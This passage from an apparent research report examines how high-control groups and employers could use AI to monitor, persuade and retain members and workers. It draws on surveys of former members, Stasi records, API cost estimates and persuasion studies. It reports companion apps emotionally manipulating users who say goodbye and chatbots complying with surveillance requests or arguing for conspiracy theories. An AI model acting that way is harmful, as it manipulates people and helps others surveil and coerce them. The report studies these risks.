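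Drifting away without formally leaving can spare a person the worst penalties. According to The Open University, some former members never formally denounce the group and keep seeing relatives inside it, although they no longer share its worldview. This works only if the group tolerates inactivity. One respondent in the British survey by Dave and colleagues saw no option but to lie. The respondent had to report their preaching activity every month. Members phoned or texted after a single missed meeting, and after several absences two elders visited to find out whether the person had doubts.

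People who leave openly can lose almost everyone they know in a single day through shunning. One respondent left at 17 and lost both parents and every friend. Another was homeless when former friends began crossing the road to avoid her. Some people go back, and one respondent wrote that "you return to the religion as you have no choice". The threat of shunning also affects people who have not left. A woman who was afraid of expulsion worried less about herself than about her devout, elderly mother, who would lose her only daughter and only grandchild.

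People who left often faced other penalties besides shunning. Of the 103 people who answered a question about obstacles after leaving, 40 reported stalking or harassment by the group and 26 reported threats. Almost half said the group had damaged their reputation. When asked what mattered most for recovery, 87% of 101 respondents named family, friends and relationships, which shunning takes away, while 30% named housing.

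Half of the survey's respondents had been born or raised in their groups, which makes it unusually informative about people who never chose to join. However, the respondents were not a random sample. The same limitation applies to an Australian inquiry. Parliament of Victoria's *Impact of high-control groups revealed* (2025) presents 317 responses to an anonymous questionnaire for people with experience of such groups. Anonymity makes it safer to answer, but people still chose whether to take part. Of the 317 respondents, 38% said a friend or family member had brought them in, so leaving may put at risk a relationship that is older than their membership.

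### Who gets into the samples

Former members of closed groups are hard to find, so researchers often use snowball sampling, in which participants pass the questionnaire on to others they know. The results then depend on who receives it first. Langone, a psychologist who works with former members, compared two American surveys that used this method, one published by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins in 1986 and his own, reported in 1992.

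| | Conway and colleagues | Langone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Former members surveyed | 426 | about 300 |
| Groups they came from | 48 | 101 |
| Deprogrammed | 70% | 13% |
| From the Unification Church | 44% | 5% |
| Average years in the group | 2.7 | 6.7 |

The people in the earlier survey had closer ties to organizations of worried parents, which had often arranged the deprogramming. Readers would conclude from that survey that people rarely leave without help, and from Langone's that they usually leave on their own. Langone thought the earlier population had led parents and professionals to see every group as a version of the Unification Church.

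Barker reports that several studies found deprogrammed former members considerably more critical of their groups than those who had left on their own. The deprogrammed members may have had worse experiences, or the deprogrammers may have taught them to describe their experiences as brainwashing. People who drift away after a few months and never contact a support group are largely missing from both surveys.

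Interviewing current members creates the opposite problem, since they may repeat the official view or fear that leaders will hear what they say. The best remedy is to list everyone at the start and follow all of them, as Barker did with her workshop volunteers. Few groups would allow this, especially the most closed ones.

### Which causes monitoring could reach

Members of the Unification Church could hardly discuss doubts with outsiders, whom they saw as satanic, or with fellow members, who might feel obliged to tell the leaders. Some talked to Barker, who lived among them but was not a member.

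A case in the survey by Dave and colleagues shows how a group can discover forbidden behaviour without technology. Shincheonji, a South Korean religious movement, recruited a British student through Instagram. Her teachers forbade her to look things up on Google, which they called "poison". She did so anyway, felt guilty and told a friend in her class, who kept pressing her to confess to her mentor. The mentor reprimanded her and made her write a letter of apology to God. She left only when the pandemic moved the group's activities online, which gave her an opportunity to leave.

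Her search broke the group's control of information, but the group learned of it only because she told someone. Software that recorded searches or messages would not need the friend. The causes of leaving differ in how far they depend on such gaps:

| What leads to leaving | Needs outside contact? | Needs privacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Friends or family outside | Yes | Yes, if leaders disapprove of them |
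| A close relationship inside | No | Yes, if rules forbid it or members inform |
| Discovering leaders' hypocrisy | Sometimes | Often, to compare notes with others |
| Gradually taking less part | No | Yes, absences must go unnoticed |
| Exhaustion and poor conditions | No | No |
| Failure of the group's promises | No | No |

One inference from these studies, which mostly predate digital monitoring, is that leaders with better surveillance could interfere with the first four causes but not stop members from being hungry, tired or disappointed. Sudden decisions like those Beckford described would be hard to predict because there may be no plan to detect, though the chance conversations that prompted some of them would be easier to record or prevent.

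## What does AI add to the monitoring of members?

Until recently, watching people closely required a lot of other people. The best-documented case is the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany. At the end of the 1980s it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the agency that took charge of its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, so there was one full-time employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives lower totals of about 85,000 and 142,000 for the 1980s. Even by that count, about one East German in 75 worked for the Stasi in some way.

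Watching a crowd could take more people than were in it. For a 1982 football match in East Berlin, the Stasi planned to seat 1,284 of its own staff around 300 West German visitors. The seating plan appears in *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader from Germany's federal archives.

Monitoring letters and phone calls also took a lot of work. In October 1989 mail control employed 2,192 officers, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi documents. They picked out letters by address, handwriting or appearance, steamed them open, copied them and tried to return them to the post within twelve hours. According to an internal Stasi thesis, one reader got through about 800 letters a day, a figure the Bundesarchiv finds hard to believe. The department that tapped domestic calls had just over 1,000 staff. By the late 1980s it could listen to at most 4,000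 calls at once, but it had far too few people to evaluate them. Stasi rules in the Stasi-Mediathek required the department to write up what it heard as a full transcript or a summary report.

Interception also missed whatever people were too careful to write down or say on the phone. To learn what they really thought, the Stasi needed informers at pub tables and family parties. Open supporters of the ruling party made poor informers because nobody confided in them.

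A small group can watch its members much more easily than a large one. At the Stasi's ratio of one watcher for every 57 people, a community the size of Gloriavale, with about 600 people, would need ten or eleven watchers. Members of a commune also see one another at work and at meals. AI therefore probably adds less to monitoring in a convent or a commune than in an organization whose members are numerous, spread out or in daily contact with outsiders.

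### What current systems can do

Software can now do much of the work those officers did. It can transcribe recorded speech and summarize long texts. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists summarizing, translating and judging the sentiment of a text among the tasks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do well. Some models can also work directly from the recording. Google Cloud's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, takes text, images, video and audio at a single input price.

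Other systems match faces to names, turning camera footage into a list of where a known person has been. They also link that list to other records, such as payments or car registrations. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems that governments, police forces and armies have used. One is the face-recognition payment system on the Moscow metro, which draws on passport and other administrative databases. Officials introduced it to speed up fare payment, but by 2022 police had also used it to find 141 people whom they detained over protests. Members of an organization might likewise accept a face scanner for opening doors and later find that it records who was out at night.

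Software can also compare a person's recent records with her earlier ones and flag changes in behaviour, such as missing meetings, writing to friends less or messaging someone new.

None of this requires the most advanced AI. Sania and colleagues concluded that authoritarian uses do not depend on highly capable models. Authorities in the Chinese region of Xinjiang gathered biometric, medical, location and phone data on the Uyghur minority, but they used simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions to decide whom to detain.

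A chatbot may also advise an organization that has no experts of its own. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* reports much poorer results from Microsoft's Copilot, whose ideas were mostly generic, although it readily suggested monitoring private communications indiscriminately. The two tests differ too much to show a trend. Refusals by commercial chatbots are a weak barrier anyway, because an organization can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter without its maker's supervision.

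### The price of reading one person's messages

Suppose a member sends and receives 15,000 words a day, counting written messages and transcribed calls. The cost of monitoring her rises or falls in proportion to this assumed figure. AI companies charge by the token, which is a short piece of text. Orbit's *OpenAI API Pricing 2026* (2026) equates one token with roughly 0.75 words. Her messages and calls therefore come to 15,000 / 0.75 = 20,000 tokens of input a day, and a 300-word report on them adds 300 / 0.75 = 400 tokens of output.

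In October 2026 OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, one of its cheapest models, according to CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026). Reading her day costs

20,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 + 400 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.0020 + $0.0002 = $0.0022

or about 80 cents a year. The table adds two dearer models at the prices that Google Cloud lists for December 2026.

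| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | One member for a day | 1,000 members for a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.0022 | $803 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 and $3.75 | $0.0165 | $6,023 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 and $20 | $0.0880 | $32,120 |

These totals are rough. Some models reason at length before they answer, and companies bill that reasoning as output. With Luna, 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning would raise the daily cost to $0.0032. But OpenAI charges half price for work that can wait.

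A person who reads 250 words a minute would need an hour to read the same 15,000 words. She could cover eight members in a working day, so 1,000 members would need 125 readers. Reading the messages of everyone in East Germany at this rate would have taken two million people, about 22 times the Stasi's full-time staff. Processing the same messages with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $13 million a year.

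The estimate leaves out the cost of getting the messages. An employer that runs its workers' email accounts already has them, but a religious group whose members use private phones may not. The estimate also leaves out the people who must act on what the software finds, and it doesn't show whether the summaries are accurate.

### Flight-risk models

A flight-risk model is software that uses records about people to estimate how likely each of them is to leave soon. The model in *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) uses public data and accounts for competing employers and for how one departure can prompt another. The paper suggests that firms could add internal records, such as performance evaluations. Personnel departments could then target the people likely to leave soon, either to keep them or to prepare for losing them. Such a model might have rated Claire Headley a high risk as soon as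 her husband left.

*WELD* (2025) gives some idea of how accurate such predictions are, though from a tiny sample. Researchers recorded facial expressions at a workplace and used each person's first 30 active days to try to predict who would leave. Of the 27 people with enough data, 14 left during the study. The best of three models had an AUC of 0.786, meaning it would score a randomly chosen leaver above a randomly chosen stayer about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most informative signs were how much a person's disgust and sadness varied.

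The models did less well on other measures. The three models classified 17, 18 and 20 of the 27 people correctly, while predicting that everyone would leave would have been correct for 14. When the researchers tested whether a model could rank people by how soon they left, it scored 0.52, barely better than chance. They suspected that much of the apparent success reflected which people had stayed long enough to be included in the data, and they declined to propose facial expressions alone as a predictor.

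### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags when few members are planning to leave. Suppose 20 of an organization's 1,000 members are planning to leave, and software catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It flags 16 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 65 people flagged, about a quarter, are planning to leave.

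In general, if *p* is the share of members planning to leave, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The result depends heavily on *p*, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Planning to leave, out of 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
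|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |

About half the people in the *WELD* sample left, so a detector tested on them would look much better than it would in a group that hardly anyone leaves.

The detector in this example is also far better than the one in that study. If the scores of leavers and stayers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 80% of leavers and wrongly flags 5% of stayers has an AUC of about 0.96. At the study's AUC of 0.786, it would catch only about 30% of leavers with the same rate of false alarms. It would find 6 of the 20 leavers and wrongly flag 49 stayers, so about one alarm in nine would be real.

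An ordinary employer may find even the better detector useless. If the employer offers $5,000 to each of the 65 people flagged, it spends $325,000 to reach 16 who were thinking of leaving, or more than $20,000 for each. Some of them will take the money and leave later. If it instead questions the flagged workers about their loyalty, it may annoy the 49 who had no plans to leave, and they can resign.

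But a leader who can question anyone he likes can interview just the 65 flagged members. At an hour each, this takes 65 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all 1,000 members. The detector missed only four of the people planning to leave, so if the interviews exposed all the others, a member planning to leave would face an 80% chance of discovery, well above the 30% at which the member in the earlier exit calculation gave up. Real interviews would do worse, since some people would lie successfully and some loyal members might confess to doubts they hardly had.

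The leader may not mind false alarms, because each one reminds a loyal member that someone is watching. But if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of loyal members each month and its errors were independent, a loyal member would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of being flagged at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, perhaps because they are unhappy or have relatives outside the group. Treating these loyal members as suspects could give them a new reason to leave.

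### Silence and distrust

Monitoring can affect members whom nobody questions. According to the Bundesarchiv, East Germans who disagreed with the government spoke very cautiously and hid what they believed. Lichter and colleagues quote a 1992 account by Popplewell, who thought knowing the Stasi was watching prevented "independent discussion in all but the smallest groups". People with doubts may then never learn that others share them.

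Lichter and colleagues tested whether the damage outlasted the Stasi. Simply comparing places with many and few informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were already discontented. The researchers therefore compared counties on either side of district borders. Berlin decided nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office chose its own methods, so these counties could have very different numbers of informers while living under much the same policies.

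In surveys from 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi had ceased to exist, people in areas where it had had more informers trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and earned less. Raising the density of informers by one standard deviation, which is more than a third of the average level, lowered trust by a modest 0.1 of a standard deviation and income by 84 euros a month.

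The East German data are better evidence about distrust than about self-censorship, since nobody measured what people held back at the time. The surveillance also relied on friends and colleagues who informed on people. Software that reads messages might silence members online without damaging their trust in one another, but we cannot tell from these data whether it would.

Self-censorship, like the decision to leave, depends on what people believe the watchers can do. East Germans took clicks on the phone line and slow mail as signs of interception, often wrongly. In one joke, a man who kept saying on the phone that his line was tapped lost his telephone for slandering the Stasi.

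### Errors, ignored reports and unwilling staff

Frightened members are also poor sources of information. The Bundesarchiv points out that a state that punishes disagreement cannot reliably find out what its people think. A model that reads every message has the same problem, because members write only what they dare to.

The records may be wrong as well. Sania and colleagues note that American police databases, which feed a national network of number-plate cameras, are often out of date or mistaken. In tests of an Amsterdam system for detecting welfare fraud, the software was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens. Human checks do not always catch such errors. Investigative reports say that Israeli military analysts spent only 20 seconds checking each target that a system called Lavender picked out. Such errors make monitoring less effective, but they may not protect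 members, since a leader who can punish on suspicion has little reason to correct them.

Leaders can also ignore accurate reports. In 1957 the East German leader Walter Ulbricht complained that the Stasi's reports on the public mood were harming the party, and the Stasi sharply cut them back. In November 1989 Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, told parliament that much of what it had reported had "not always" been taken into account. AI can summarize more reports than a leader could read, but he may still ignore the summaries if he doesn't want to hear that his members are unhappy.

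Surveillance also depends on people who are willing to carry it out. *The Stasi Files Unveiled* puts the turnover of informers at about 10% a year. During the 1980s many got out by gradually withdrawing, or by telling a friend or a pastor what they were doing, which made them useless as spies. Full-time officers grew frustrated as East Germany's crisis deepened and more people wanted to emigrate. In 1989 they were heavily armed but did not resist the opening of the Berlin Wall or the crowds who occupied their offices.

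AI could reduce this dependence. An organization that uses software to read and transcribe needs fewer people, so there are fewer who might refuse, leak or quit. A few loyal technicians are also easier to find than thousands of informers. The organization still needs people to question the members whom the software flags and to stop them from leaving.

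## Can AI persuade people to stay?

An organization that knows which members are wavering may try to persuade them to stay, and it can use a chatbot to do so at any hour. The chatbot might convince a member that leaving is wrong or pointless. She might become attached to it and so have more to lose by leaving. Or it might only delay her on the day she plans to go. These effects can occur separately. For example, people can give up a belief without leaving, or spend an extra minute in a conversation they resent.

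### Changing a belief

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that an AI's arguments reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they already held by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, argued against each person's theory with evidence chosen for that person, while a control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. The study tested a claim from influential theories in psychology that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs.

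In June 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reported that the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the published analysis and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted in September cover 2,044 believers and again show a drop of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

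A group with doubtful doctrines needs a chatbot that can argue people into a belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this version in both directions.

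Safeguards reduced persuasion in the later experiments. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promoting a theory raised belief by just 4.6 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, so an organization could choose one of those models instead.

Political opinions move by similar amounts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to a person's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual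 added less than one point. Confession files might therefore add little to a group's ability to persuade, although the models in these experiments had people's attitudes and demographic details, not their secrets.

Training increased the persuasive effect further. At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group could run the small model on a laptop, but the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, which a group could not download.

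AI was more persuasive than even very good human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how far each persuader moved opinion on British policy issues, compared with a neutral chat.

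| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---:|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart.

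The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity raised it by 7 pence. But the AI and the canvassers were strangers to the people they talked to, and a mentor whom a member has trusted for years might do better than either.

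### How quickly the effect fades

Choices that people feel strongly about seem harder to shift. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris to more than 2,300 Americans (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Vargiu and Nai's commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), reports a shift in candidate preference of two to three points. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more wary.

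Most of these effects shrank within months:

| What the AI changed | Immediate effect | Follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy belief | Down about 20% | 2 months | Effect still present |
| Candidate preference | 2–3 points | 1 month | About a third |
| Policy opinions, GPT-4o | Varied by issue | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Policy opinions, several models | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 1.9 points |
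| Gifts to charity | 21 pence | 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The participants had a single conversation, or a few on different issues, whereas an organization could make its members talk to a chatbot every week. Suppose one conversation moves a member by 10 points and half of the remaining effect fades each month. After six months, less than 0.2 points are left. If she has a new conversation every month and each adds another 10 points, the total just after each conversation approaches 20 points (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …), then fades to about 10 before the next. Later conversations might add much less than the first because they repeat its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

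### Attachment and flattery

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research finding that these conversations can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, users described something like grief. Many of these apps still lose a large share of their users in the long run, despite some users' strong attachment and single sessions that can last as long as those of video games.

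If a group owned the AI companion, a member who left would lose it along with her friends. While she stayed, it might also make her less lonely, so she would feel less need for the outside friendships that often lead people to leave. A companion from outside the group could have the opposite effect by giving her something to confide in that does not report to the leaders. Both possibilities are inferred from research on people who chose to download an app.

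Chatbots also tend to flatter people and repeat their opinions back to them, partly because developers train them on the answers that users like. It is less clear that agreement wins trust. In the first of four experiments by Costello and colleagues (2026), people found the AI more collaborative when it argued for a theory they half believed than when it argued against it, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. But among the conversations from all four experiments in which the AI followed its instructions, people rated it more highly when it argued against the theory. A friendly manner may matter more than agreement. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was wrong.

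Agreement could slow a change of mind even if nobody intended it to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of people with personal AI assistants. At each step the assistant updates its picture of the user by a fraction *λ* of the gap between them, and she moves a fraction *α* of the way back towards that picture, which is always slightly out of date. She also learns from the world around her at a rate *w*. If that world changes by a steady amount *v* per step, and we ignore random variation and differences between neighbours, their equations imply that she ends up trailing it by

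(*v* / *w*)(1 + *α* / *λ*)

With *α* at 0.2 and *λ* at 0.05, she trails five times as far behind as she would without the assistant. She may not notice, because in the model people keep using an assistant that agrees with them. The model assumes that assistants influence their users' values, so it is not evidence that they do.

Flattery is poorly suited to keeping people in a closed group, because a chatbot that agrees with whoever is talking will also agree with a member's doubts. Leaders would need a chatbot that defends the doctrine against those doubts, as some religious chatbots do.

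### Answering a goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep people talking when they say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular ones in 200 conversations each, using GPT-4o to play the user. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. Five of the apps tried to manipulate the user emotionally in 374 of their 1,000 replies, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

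The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

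| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after the reply (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral reply | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 46 |
| Saying it is too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Claiming to be hurt | "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Demanding an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 60 |
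| Hinting at something more | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Acting out restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 74 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. A few other replies ignored the goodbye, but the experiments did not test this kind of reply. The neutral reply in the second experiment was "Okay. That's all for now".

All five tactics delayed people. The hint made them curious, and the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the delay. Feeling guilty had no detectable effect, perhaps because nobody had used the companion for more than 15 minutes. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people sent at least one more message. Three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. After the companion pretended to grab their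 arm, one person offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

People resented pleading and restraint most. The hint delayed them longest, but they hardly objected to it and were no keener to quit than after a neutral reply. However, these ratings came from people imagining an app, and nobody recorded whether real users quit.

The extra time was 26 to 82 seconds on average. That could matter to a member with only a few minutes to get away, such as Claire Headley on her trip to the optometrist, but someone escaping in secret would not tell the organization's chatbot that she was leaving. Delay is a more realistic threat to a member who announces that she is going. If a chatbot kept her talking or persuaded her to stay for one more meeting, leaders and relatives would have time to reach her.

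### From volunteers to members

None of these experiments specifically recruited members of high-control organizations. Their participants had agreed to take part, could stop early and lost nothing by disagreeing. They could also hear opposing views between the conversation and the follow-up.

Some of these differences suggest that AI would persuade members more effectively. A closed group can repeat a conversation as often as it likes and keep out the competing arguments that may partly explain why opinions drifted back in the experiments. It can also use sermons, friends and mentors to reinforce the chatbot's message.

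A chatbot can answer a member's doubt only if she admits to it, and fear discourages her from doing so. If she types what her leaders want to see, the chatbot will record a success even though she hasn't changed her mind. Compulsion might also provoke anger, as the restraint reply did. And people who have believed for decades may already believe about as strongly as they can. In the policy experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who already leaned towards its position.

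Even a real change in belief may not change what a member does. In the earlier rule for deciding whether to try to leave, persuasion lowers *B*, what she thinks she would gain by getting out. Suppose a chatbot cuts *B* from 100 to 90, while the penalty for failing stays at 200 and the cost of trying at 10. The highest risk of being caught that she will accept falls from 0.30 to 80 / 290, or about 0.28. Only a member whose risk lay between those two figures would now stay instead of trying to leave. For her to stay regardless of the risk, the chatbot would have to cut *B* to 10.

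People also sometimes stay for reasons other than doctrine. In the studies of the Unification Church, outside ties and exhaustion seemed to explain leaving better than loss of belief. If that holds for other groups, a chatbot that replaced outside friendships could do more to keep people in than one that won arguments about theology. Researchers know much less about the effect of replacing friendships than about persuasion through argument.

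### Turning the dialogue against the doctrine

A member who can reach an outside chatbot can use the same kind of conversation to examine what her group has taught her. The evidence that this works is in some ways better than the evidence that AI can persuade her to stay. The 2024 experiments changed the minds of committed believers, while the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories used undecided people.

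*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect for a belief tied to political identity. Among 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election, talking to an AI that checked those claims reduced confidence more than a simple statement that the theory was wrong. Confidence fell most among the strongest believers, though it also had the most room to fall. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that such conversations can work even when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect does not seem to depend on special respect for machines.

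Arguing against a false theory also had some advantages over arguing for it. In the first of the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, 16% of people who heard the case against moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for. When the AI had misled people, a second conversation that corrected its false claims lowered their belief by 19 points, to below its level before the first conversation. If members of a closed group respond in the same way, one good conversation with an outsider's chatbot might undo months of careful persuasion. The corrections came straight after the false claims, though, and a belief held since childhood may be much harder to change.

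The last of those experiments also asked people to write a social media post about the theory. Among people who heard the case against it, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Hearing the case in favour had much less effect on what people would post. Doubts might therefore spread among members more readily than new enthusiasm. But the participants risked nothing by posting, while a member who voices doubts may lose her family.

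Some teachings are easier to test than others. An AI can show a member that a prophecy failed or that a court ruled against her leader, which is relevant to the hypocrisy former members often mention. But it can't show her that there is no hell. An AI can also tell her how to rent a room or apply for identity papers, which could help her even if her beliefs don't change.

All of this depends on a member reaching the chatbot without her leaders finding out. The British student in Shincheonji had to hide only her use of a search engine, and the group still learned what she had looked up. If leaders supply the only chatbot that members may use, they can give it whatever instructions they like, including not to offer the corrections that worked so well in the experiments, unless its maker has trained it to refuse.

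## Do monitoring and automated scheduling hold workers in or drive them out?

Workers are more likely to encounter AI as software that sets their hours and pace than as a chatbot that argues with them. Such software could hold them in by leaving them no time or money to prepare to leave, or drive them out by making the job worse. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on what a worker would lose by quitting.

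### How software runs a shift

Algorithmic management is software that assigns, times, rates or disciplines work. A December 2024 report on Amazon by the US Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, describes how this works in a warehouse. For someone at a computer workstation, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. **Assignment.** An order appears on a packer's screen, and she fetches the box and the items.
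2. **Pace.** A timer restarts each time a worker scans an item. One man had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, and trips to the toilet counted against his average.
3. **Counting.** Workers reported targets of up to 350 items an hour for stowing, 450 for picking and 600 for sealing small packages. At 600 an hour, a worker repeats the same movements every six seconds, or 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.
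4. **Ranking.** A message told one packer that she was 8th out of 63 that morning.
5. **Idle time.** The system records periods when a worker is inactive or has logged off without a valid reason.
6. **Discipline.** Amazon disciplines workers who cannot keep up.

Amazon denies having fixed quotas. In its reply, it called the report factually wrong, selective and outdated. The reported targets come mostly from interviews with workers and vary between warehouses and jobs.

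Software has also begun to move people between tasks. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) describes a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move to busier spots. Amazon says managers stay in charge, but Fadilpasic's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026) reports that managers have often overridden its staffing software because they thought it missed what was happening on the floor. The company now plans to enforce the software's decisions, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). Enforcement would remove the little slack that workers get when a manager keeps an extra person on their line.

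On a delivery or ride platform, an app does most of the supervising. It offers a courier or driver a job, gives her a short time to accept, and tracks her phone during the trip. The customer rates her afterwards. Platforms can use ratings and acceptance records to decide who gets better jobs or first choice of shifts. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that six of seven large US platforms used opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay. Platforms can also suspend workers, often without an effective way to appeal, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

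### How common it is

Estimates of how common monitoring and scheduling tools are depend on whom researchers ask. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers for a study published in 2025. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan. The survey covered 15 uses, from planning shifts to detecting fatigue, and not all of the tools involve AI. Tools for punishing poor performance were much rarer, at 14% across all six countries.

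Workers report less monitoring and algorithmic management than firms do. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) presents a survey by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that the survey had 70,316 respondents. Software allocated shifts to 24% of EU workers, allocated tasks to 21%, and monitored the hours of 37%. Only 2% experienced strong forms of both monitoring and algorithmic management. The surveys of firms and workers do not necessarily conflict, because a firm counts as an adopter even if its tool covers only a few of its staff.

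Monitoring is far heavier for people who work entirely through online platforms, such as freelance programmers and teachers. In a European survey of these workers, three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications and half reported screen surveillance, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026).

### Evidence that it drives people out

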